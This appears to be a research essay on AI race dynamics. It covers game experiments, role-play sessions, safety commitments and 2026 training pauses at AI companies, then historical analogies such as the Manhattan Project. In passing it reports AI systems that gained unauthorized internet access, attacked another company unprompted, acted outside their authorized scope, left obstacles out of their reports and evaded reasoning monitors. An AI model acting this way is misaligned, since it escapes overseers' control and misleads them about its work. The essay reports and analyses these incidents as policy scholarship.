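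The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed regressions, the coefficient is 0.61 or 0.64, so a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe. This would raise an even chance to about 65 percent. These figures apply to a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average.

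The preregistered regression gives a coefficient of only 0.28, which narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). This regression accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, so part of the larger estimate may reflect those lasting differences rather than responses to the rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading either figure as a causal effect, because both players' earlier choices shaped each move. A computer opponent that chose at random would give a cleaner test.

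The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. This effect is significant in the regression that includes each player's first-round choice (a coefficient of −0.30, p = 0.048), but not in the one without it (−0.24, p = 0.11). After choosing Unsafe themselves, however, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler regressions with a single effect for race position, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but not significantly.

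The researchers then simulated a population in which each player follows one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. The simulation fitted the experiment best when earnings only weakly influenced these switches and players sometimes switched at random. The simulation shows that copying a rival can sustain unsafe behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the participants had worked out a good strategy.

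Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much rivalry adds to risk-taking. The unsafe option also paid more in each round whatever the rival did, so both the reward and the rivalry gave participants a reason to choose it. Separating the two effects would require a second group that ran the same race alone against a fixed target.

### Falling behind in a patent race

Experiments on patent races also study leaders and followers, but players choose how much to spend on research, not how much danger to accept. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a theory of such races by the economists Harris and Vickers. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were still within reach, and followers kept competing as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, but Zizzo notes that players in general invested more as they advanced. He concludes that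 the results give the theory only limited support.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports an experiment in which randomly paired players started either level or with one ahead. Tied players put in the most effort, leaders put in less, and players who were behind put in the least. This is evidence against the idea that falling behind makes people push harder.

The cost of speed may explain the difference. A follower in a patent race has to spend money to catch up and will probably lose it. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the faster option paid more immediately, and players who lost did not bear its risk. Frontier developers are more like firms in a patent race, since each new model costs a great deal to train. A developer that falls far behind might therefore give up, while two that are level might push hardest. That would fit the finding by Armstrong and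 colleagues that, when everyone knows who is ahead, close races are the most dangerous.

The patent-race players also invested more after a round in which they benefited from knowledge spillovers. Gan expects developers to slow down if they publish everything they learn, but his result depends on a shared danger that was absent from the patent race.

### When everyone loses together

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, choosing Unsafe endangered only the participant who chose it, whereas a catastrophe would also strike the developer that came second. Participants therefore had two reasons for caution that developers would lack. They bore the whole risk of choosing Unsafe, while a developer, as Gan points out, bears only part of the shared hazard that its speed adds. They could also stay safe by losing the race. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only stable strategy of the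 four was to start with Safe and then copy the rival, because against an Unsafe rival this kept the player half a step behind and out of danger. Despite these two reasons for caution, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

But a shared danger also gives rivals a reason to cooperate, and experiments on climate change test how far people do so. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original game, devised by Milinski and colleagues. Six people received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all faced a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing their remaining money.

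When the risk of loss was 90 percent, members of a group that split the cost equally kept €20 each, while members of a group that gave nothing could expect to keep only €4 each. Yet only about half the groups reached the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups in the experiment narrowly missed the target. A near miss is the worst result, because players give up much of their money and still risk losing the rest.

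These groups knew exactly how much was enough, but AI developers have no such figure. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that people almost always cooperated to avoid danger when they knew where it began, even if they were unsure how bad the damage would be. When they were unsure where it began, cooperation collapsed. This gives some experimental support to Yudkowsky's claim that an unknown threshold leaves governments with no definite limit to agree on.

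Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point people can tolerate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) summarize the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. In groups of ten, each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool stayed below a threshold, each player lost €15.

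| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the drop. Cheap chips could supply only 100, so success usually required expensive ones. If the threshold lies in a range of 10 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of a €15 loss by about 10 percentage points, which is worth about €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips, the same chip is worth only about €0.75, less than it costs.

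The tolerable range therefore depends on how large the loss is compared with what someone gives up by holding back. By the same arithmetic, a loss of €150 would make an expensive chip worth buying even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A developer that counted the full harm of a catastrophe might likewise hold back even if the threshold were very uncertain, but one that counted only its own share of the harm might not.

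Warnings could narrow the range of possible thresholds in time to prevent disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues tested such warnings with 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia, who played a ten-round game like Milinski's in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and some that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation. It also made disaster less common, but not reliably.

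A comparable warning about AI would have to show roughly how capable a system can become before humans lose control of it. An accident that showed only that some danger exists would be much less precise than either warning in the experiment.

These climate games have a shared danger but no race, since a player who gives less keeps more money but does not overtake anyone. Players do race in the game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, but they face no shared danger. So none of these experiments tests Tan's central disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh, which is whether competitors for a prize hold back when a disaster would hit them all.

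### Role-playing governments and companies

Role-play exercises let players negotiate, spy, break promises and attack one another, but their rules are much looser. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early account of a game called Intelligence Rising, argues that realistic role play can help predict how a situation would unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 later sessions of the game, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

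Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator works out the consequences, and when a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually helps determine whether the system is safe.

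Many players knew the subject well. Four sessions were for groups from AI companies, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least 25 sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments, but often neglected it themselves until the end. The parties agreed to slow down or to develop the final system jointly in only a few sessions, and usually at least one of them broke the agreement. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

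No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every session. Some players did pause development before anyone had such a system, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between competitors, and they recommend binding agreements with technical checks.

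The rules helped produce these results. The organizers designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Teams often finished their most advanced systems on the final turn, when a company had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so some findings rest on memory.

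Players also act as they imagine a company or government would. The facilitators saw players portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and companies as less responsible than either. These portrayals are evidence of what the players believed about those institutions, and many of the players came from social circles already concerned about AI.

### From volunteers to company boards

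A board that approves a new AI system risks far more than £2. Small stakes could bias an experiment in either direction, because players lose little by being careless but also gain little by winning. The 56 percent rate of Unsafe choices is therefore weak evidence of how often AI companies cut corners. The effect of an uncertain threshold is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the value of an extra contribution, which executives can calculate as well as students can.

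Boards also have more time and information than volunteers do. Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had two minutes for each decision and faced an anonymous rival. Directors can take advice for months, and company leaders can talk to their rivals, within the limits of competition law. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups of richer and poorer players avoided a shared loss much more often when they could announce what they planned to give. But those players knew how much the group had to give to avoid the loss. Hurlstone and colleagues note that players who don't know this tend to promise less than they say the group needs and then give less than they promised.

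Directors also decide on behalf of shareholders, who can replace them. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a version of the climate game with 630 students at German universities, some of whom chose representatives to play for them. Extortion here means giving less than a fair share and leaving others to make up the difference. If shareholders also choose representatives who do this, they may favour directors who expect rival companies to make up for their own lack of caution. That could still prevent a disaster if the rivals gave way, but not if their boards took the same approach.

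Sessions with real executives would be better evidence, although the executives would know that nothing was at stake. Gruetzemacher and colleagues combine the four sessions for groups from AI companies with all the others, so their results don't show whether people from those companies played differently.

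## What AI companies did under competition

Participants in the experiments and role-play sessions had little at stake, but AI companies have had to choose between speed and caution with billions of dollars of revenue at risk. If rivalry puts a company that stops alone at a disadvantage, as the third premise holds, we would expect companies to loosen their safety commitments when competitors press them and almost never to slow down. Their written commitments fit this prediction fairly well, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026.

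### Safety commitments under pressure

Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned a "green lane" to speed AI products through fairness and ethics reviews, and would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing them. These reviews were a safeguard against problems such as biased answers rather than loss of control, but Google moved to loosen them within weeks of a rival's success.

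Three years later, Google was putting pressure on OpenAI. According to *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own as Google's Gemini 3 overtook GPT-5 on important benchmarks. OpenAI reportedly shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Those were commercial projects, so OpenAI could respond without cutting safety work. At about the same time, Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it had held back for safety evaluations.

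Some AI companies' safety policies let them relax safeguards in response to what rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower those safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, but OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to show first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Both clauses use the same reasoning as Tan's cancellation effect, in which a danger that exists whatever a company does has no effect on its decision. If several companies have such clauses, one reckless release by a competitor could allow all of them to lower their safeguards.

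In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. The new policy does not require a pause in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The change is the clearest case of rivalry weakening a commitment, because the new condition for pausing depends on the company's lead over its competitors.

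Promises are still weaker evidence than conduct. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it was becoming "increasingly cautious" about creating and deploying models as its models approached AGI. It also argued for releasing gradually stronger models so that society could adapt to each one. A company can therefore describe frequent releases as part of its safety strategy even when critics see them as racing. Better evidence comes from training runs and products that a company chose to delay.

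### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 companies delayed pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from feedback. OpenAI described its August slowdown in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and Anthropic described its own slowdown in a post on 31 August.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | What rivals did |
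|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Sales; GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September | Stricter standards for developing and testing models internally | xAI and Meta released new models |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier RL training, for several weeks | Sales; Claude Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September | Better alignment and security | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra |
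| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Sales | A research model had gained limited internet access | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
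| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, from November to January | Sales; smaller-scale research | A higher safety standard before training | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked its models' internet access and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training. METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, but they had not checked whether OpenAI had fixed them.

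The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra also ended quickly. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1.

The replacement did not clearly solve the problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra. The two score about the same on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra more often omits known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it is also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied stronger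 safeguards to it, so the company may have made the product safer without making the model better behaved.

Anthropic announced in November that it would postpone its next AI model to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Many of those people had been training models, so the move also took staff away from that work. Anthropic also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The smaller experiments that continue will recover some of the lost time, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News,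 2026), and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

No company publicly paused in response to a rival's pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed. The launches show that rivals kept selling during the pause. But both companies had trained those models earlier, so the launches reveal little about how fast they were training the next ones.

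Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But he also mentioned that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacking incidents in 2026 that involved models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI announced pauses in training, though others may have paused without announcing it.

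### What slowing down cost

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not said how large that cost was. Its revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter that included both of its training pauses. Customers could still use every model on sale, so a training pause costs money later, when the next model is late or worse than a rival's.

Investors' valuations are only weak evidence of how they reacted when OpenAI scrapped a model. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In November, it reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had scrapped the model between the two reports, but it had also put off its stock market listing until 2027, and journalists had disagreed by $20 billion about its annualized revenue. Any of these could have lowered the valuation, as could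 ordinary bargaining.

By a simple calculation, the delay would cost Anthropic at least $18 billion or so, even without rivals. If it moved all of the company's future profits back by six weeks and changed nothing else, those profits would be worth about 1.4 percent less today, at a discount rate of 12 percent a year. The $18 billion is that share of a company worth $1.3 trillion. If competitors used the six weeks to win customers permanently, Anthropic would lose more, and the extra loss would measure the rivalry incentive.

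The share price can't show that difference after only a few days. Anthropic's stock fell 13 percent from open to close on its first day of trading, eleven days before the company announced the delay. If, for illustration, a share typically moves 5 percent a day, chance alone will typically move it about 9 percent over three days. That would hide a 1.4 percent loss, and probably one several times as large. Customers have had even less chance to react, since the next model would have come out some time after its pretraining began in November.

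Six weeks is still a long time in this industry. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading US developers are often only a few months apart. Companies have often lost first place on Epoch AI's capability index within weeks of taking it, so Anthropic could easily lose the lead because of the delay. Earlier leaders kept growing after they lost first place, which may be one reason Anthropic could accept that risk.

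### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He wants developers to slow their work, but not to stop training models.

He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's terms, he thinks safety research now reduces danger quickly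 enough to make a delay worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that lessons from models too weak to escape may not apply to one that can.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their promises. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the call. But he doubted that research itself would slow, and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, which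 would do little about a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also responds to the reasoning behind the ladder in the dark. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds through how they train, inspect and restrict their models. The ladder argument is much weaker if the risk falls quickly enough from one step to the next. Amodei asserts that this is possible, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Judging whether he is right requires technical evidence on alignment.

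Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. Anthropic has recruited many people who preferred it for a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to let in outside evaluators fits this "race to the top". But outside evaluators slow a company down only a little, and rivals have copied this practice more readily than they have copied delays. Amodei acknowledges a tension, because a company has more influence over others when it leads, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

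In the second essay he outlines a US law with five parts:

- Developers assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test models, and a regulator can block their training or use.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving themselves without restraint.
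- A developer may not train or deploy a model beyond a set level of capability without adequate safeguards.

UA.News reports that, for the speed limit, he suggests a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, with exceptions for safety work. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. However fast research became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six such generations a year, and a 90-day wait four. A 75-day wait would add about 20 percent to a generation that otherwise took a year but more than double the time for one that took two months, so the rule would have the most effect when self-improvement was fastest. A developer might try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so the regulator's definition of that term would matter a great deal.

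### OpenAI's reply

Hours after the second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could not understand it. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

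They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. If the one that actually follows gets a probability of one in ten on average (using a geometric average), the model's perplexity is 10. A lower score means better prediction.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports weaknesses in using perplexity to limit AI capability, raised by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, or by outside critics. Laboratories calculate perplexity differently, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a developer could keep its model above that minimum while making it much more capable through later training. OpenAI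 also proposes using other tests.

OpenAI suggests that the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor what a model does. It proposed this 13 days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't specify where this first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would have the government decide these matters, whereas OpenAI relies on standards that developers share.

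Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and it suggests that OpenAI might slow down if it could verify what other labs were doing. But the statement is also a public argument by a company that wants its rivals to accept the same limits, so it is weaker evidence than an actual delay would have been.

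### The White House accord

President Trump rejected calls to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September 2026 he instead signed an accord on safety controls with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended but did not sign.

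The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to ensure that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that these controls work, and a board committee receives the results. The companies also agree to meet to develop common standards, which "it may make sense to codify" in law later.

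Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. More importantly for the race, the commitments cover how carefully companies develop models, but none limits how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

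The accord could still make pacing easier later, because outside auditors could give rivals some of the information that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to trust each other. To do that, the auditors would have to report how fast companies were moving, as well as whether their safeguards worked, and share enough of their findings.

### Whether the pauses are too short or serve the leaders

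One objection is that companies' pauses have been too short to matter. In Gan's model, if all three developers paused for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 71 percent. A pause of 11 days would lower it to 74 percent. A single developer's delay would achieve less, particularly if its research continued. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, but even with a generous assumption, the pauses of 2026 gained little time.

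Even a short pause can fix specific faults and show that stopping is possible. OpenAI found and repaired security flaws during its 11-day pause. Anthropic's delay would matter more if it led other companies to delay too, but in the first days of December it was too soon to tell whether it would.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that the company winning the race should not decide its speed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the companies kept raising money for more capable systems while calling for caution. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to hold back its competitors. A draft bill that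 Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, and one of the company's lobbyists promised changes to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, according to UA.News. He argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. Amodei's plan also leaves states free to set stricter rules and keeps companies liable for harm. Anthropic announced its delay after it had sold the shares in its stock market listing, though some people read Amodei's first essay as advertising for that listing.

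Whether regulation would favour the leaders depends on the rule. Licensing and audits cost a small company more in proportion to its revenue, so they can protect large companies from competition. A limit on capability has nearly the opposite effect, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while followers catch up. Amodei proposes both kinds of rule. Karpf's objection is about who makes these choices, and an independent regulator would address it better than an agreement among the companies.

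### Competition law

US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to limit output are a classic violation. Two AI companies that agreed to delay their next models, or to train them with less compute, could face that accusation, and a safety motive might not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Court held that competitors may not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

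Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could solve this legal problem by imposing the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. The White House accord cannot solve it, because a voluntary document does not exempt its signers from competition law.

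Competition law restricts agreements much more than individual decisions. Anthropic could postpone a training run without anyone's permission, and OpenAI could see this and decide separately to slow down. Pacing works much like this in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms need only watch each other and respond. But the more openly executives made their plans conditional on a rival's, the more their statements might look like an attempt to reach an agreement. Competition law makes voluntary pacing clumsier and riskier, but it does not explain why companies that say they want to slow down have taken so few steps alone.

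### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

Trump objects that the United States might lose to China if it slows down. Amodei shares part of this concern. He opposes a general halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while democracies slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and against companies that train their models on a competitor's answers.

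These measures could answer the objection in two ways. Having fewer chips would slow Chinese developers directly. If those developers rely heavily on copying American models, slower progress in the United States would also leave them less to copy. This second effect would be weak for a developer that did its own research.

The same measures make cooperation harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A government that sees a slowdown as a way to keep it behind has little reason to join. Still, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack,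 but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by six to 12 months. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. In his first essay, he hoped for an extra year or two of safety work and claimed that coordinated pacing could provide the time without giving up America's lead. But by his own estimate, a delay that long would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too, whether by agreement or for lack of chips.

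## What happened with other promising and dangerous technologies

Frontier developers have been choosing between speed and caution for only a few years, and nobody knows yet how those choices will turn out. Older technologies have longer records. If large expected gains and rivalry usually override caution, those records should include many cases where people saw a danger and could have stopped, but went ahead.

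The United States went ahead with the atomic bomb and a missile build-up, while biologists held back from some experiments with recombinant DNA and, so far, from creating mirror-image bacteria. These few cases can show what makes restraint easier or harder, but not how often it happens, partly because technologies that nobody built leave little evidence for historians.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. One of them, Leo Szilárd, tried to slow the German effort through secrecy. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) describes how he and his colleagues arranged for journals to record who had discovered something but hold back the details, so that a physicist who kept quiet could still get the credit later.

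The United States also built the atomic bomb, at a cost of about $2 billion. It expected to gain a weapon that might decide the war, and it feared that Germany would get one first. By mid-1942, German officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to matter, and they kept only a modest research programme. The Americans did not know this, and they did most of their building after Germany had in effect stopped trying to make a bomb.

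In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because his reason for joining no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test was in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Officials continued because they wanted to end the war with Japan and had already spent a great deal of money, and because some of them expected the bomb to give them leverage over the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, later said that it had not occurred to him to reconsider once Germany was beaten.

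Rivalry with Germany started the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after Germany was no longer a competitor. By then the Americans had done most of the work and the reward was close. This is a reason to doubt that AI developers will slow down once they learn that their competitors are far behind.

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could make some of the nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the heat released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Yudkowsky later used this danger in his laundry-detergent analogy. Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon found such a reaction extremely unlikely. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first test.

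They compared the energy that fusion adds to the hot air with the energy that escapes as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss, so they calculated

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

A value below 1 would mean that the air could burn. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses much more readily than they believed it does. Even then, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at temperatures higher than any bomb they were considering could reach. Including another kind of energy loss, which this figure left out, widened the margin. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

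Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later said he would have stopped work if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. Bethe rejected this account, insisting that ignition was impossible, not just unlikely.

Either way, the physicists knew which quantity to calculate, and Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows this for AI. But even good physicists can get such a calculation wrong. In 1954 the designers of a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout harmed people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The yield was off by a factor of 2.5, which is larger than the 1.6 margin in the ignition report, although the pessimistic assumptions behind the 1.6 gave extra protection.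 The atmosphere's survival is also only weak evidence that the decision was sound, since nobody would be around to study the case if it had ignited.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the American missiles built in response, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

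John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but much of his evidence came from spy flights that he wanted to keep secret. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistaken belief in a gap by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

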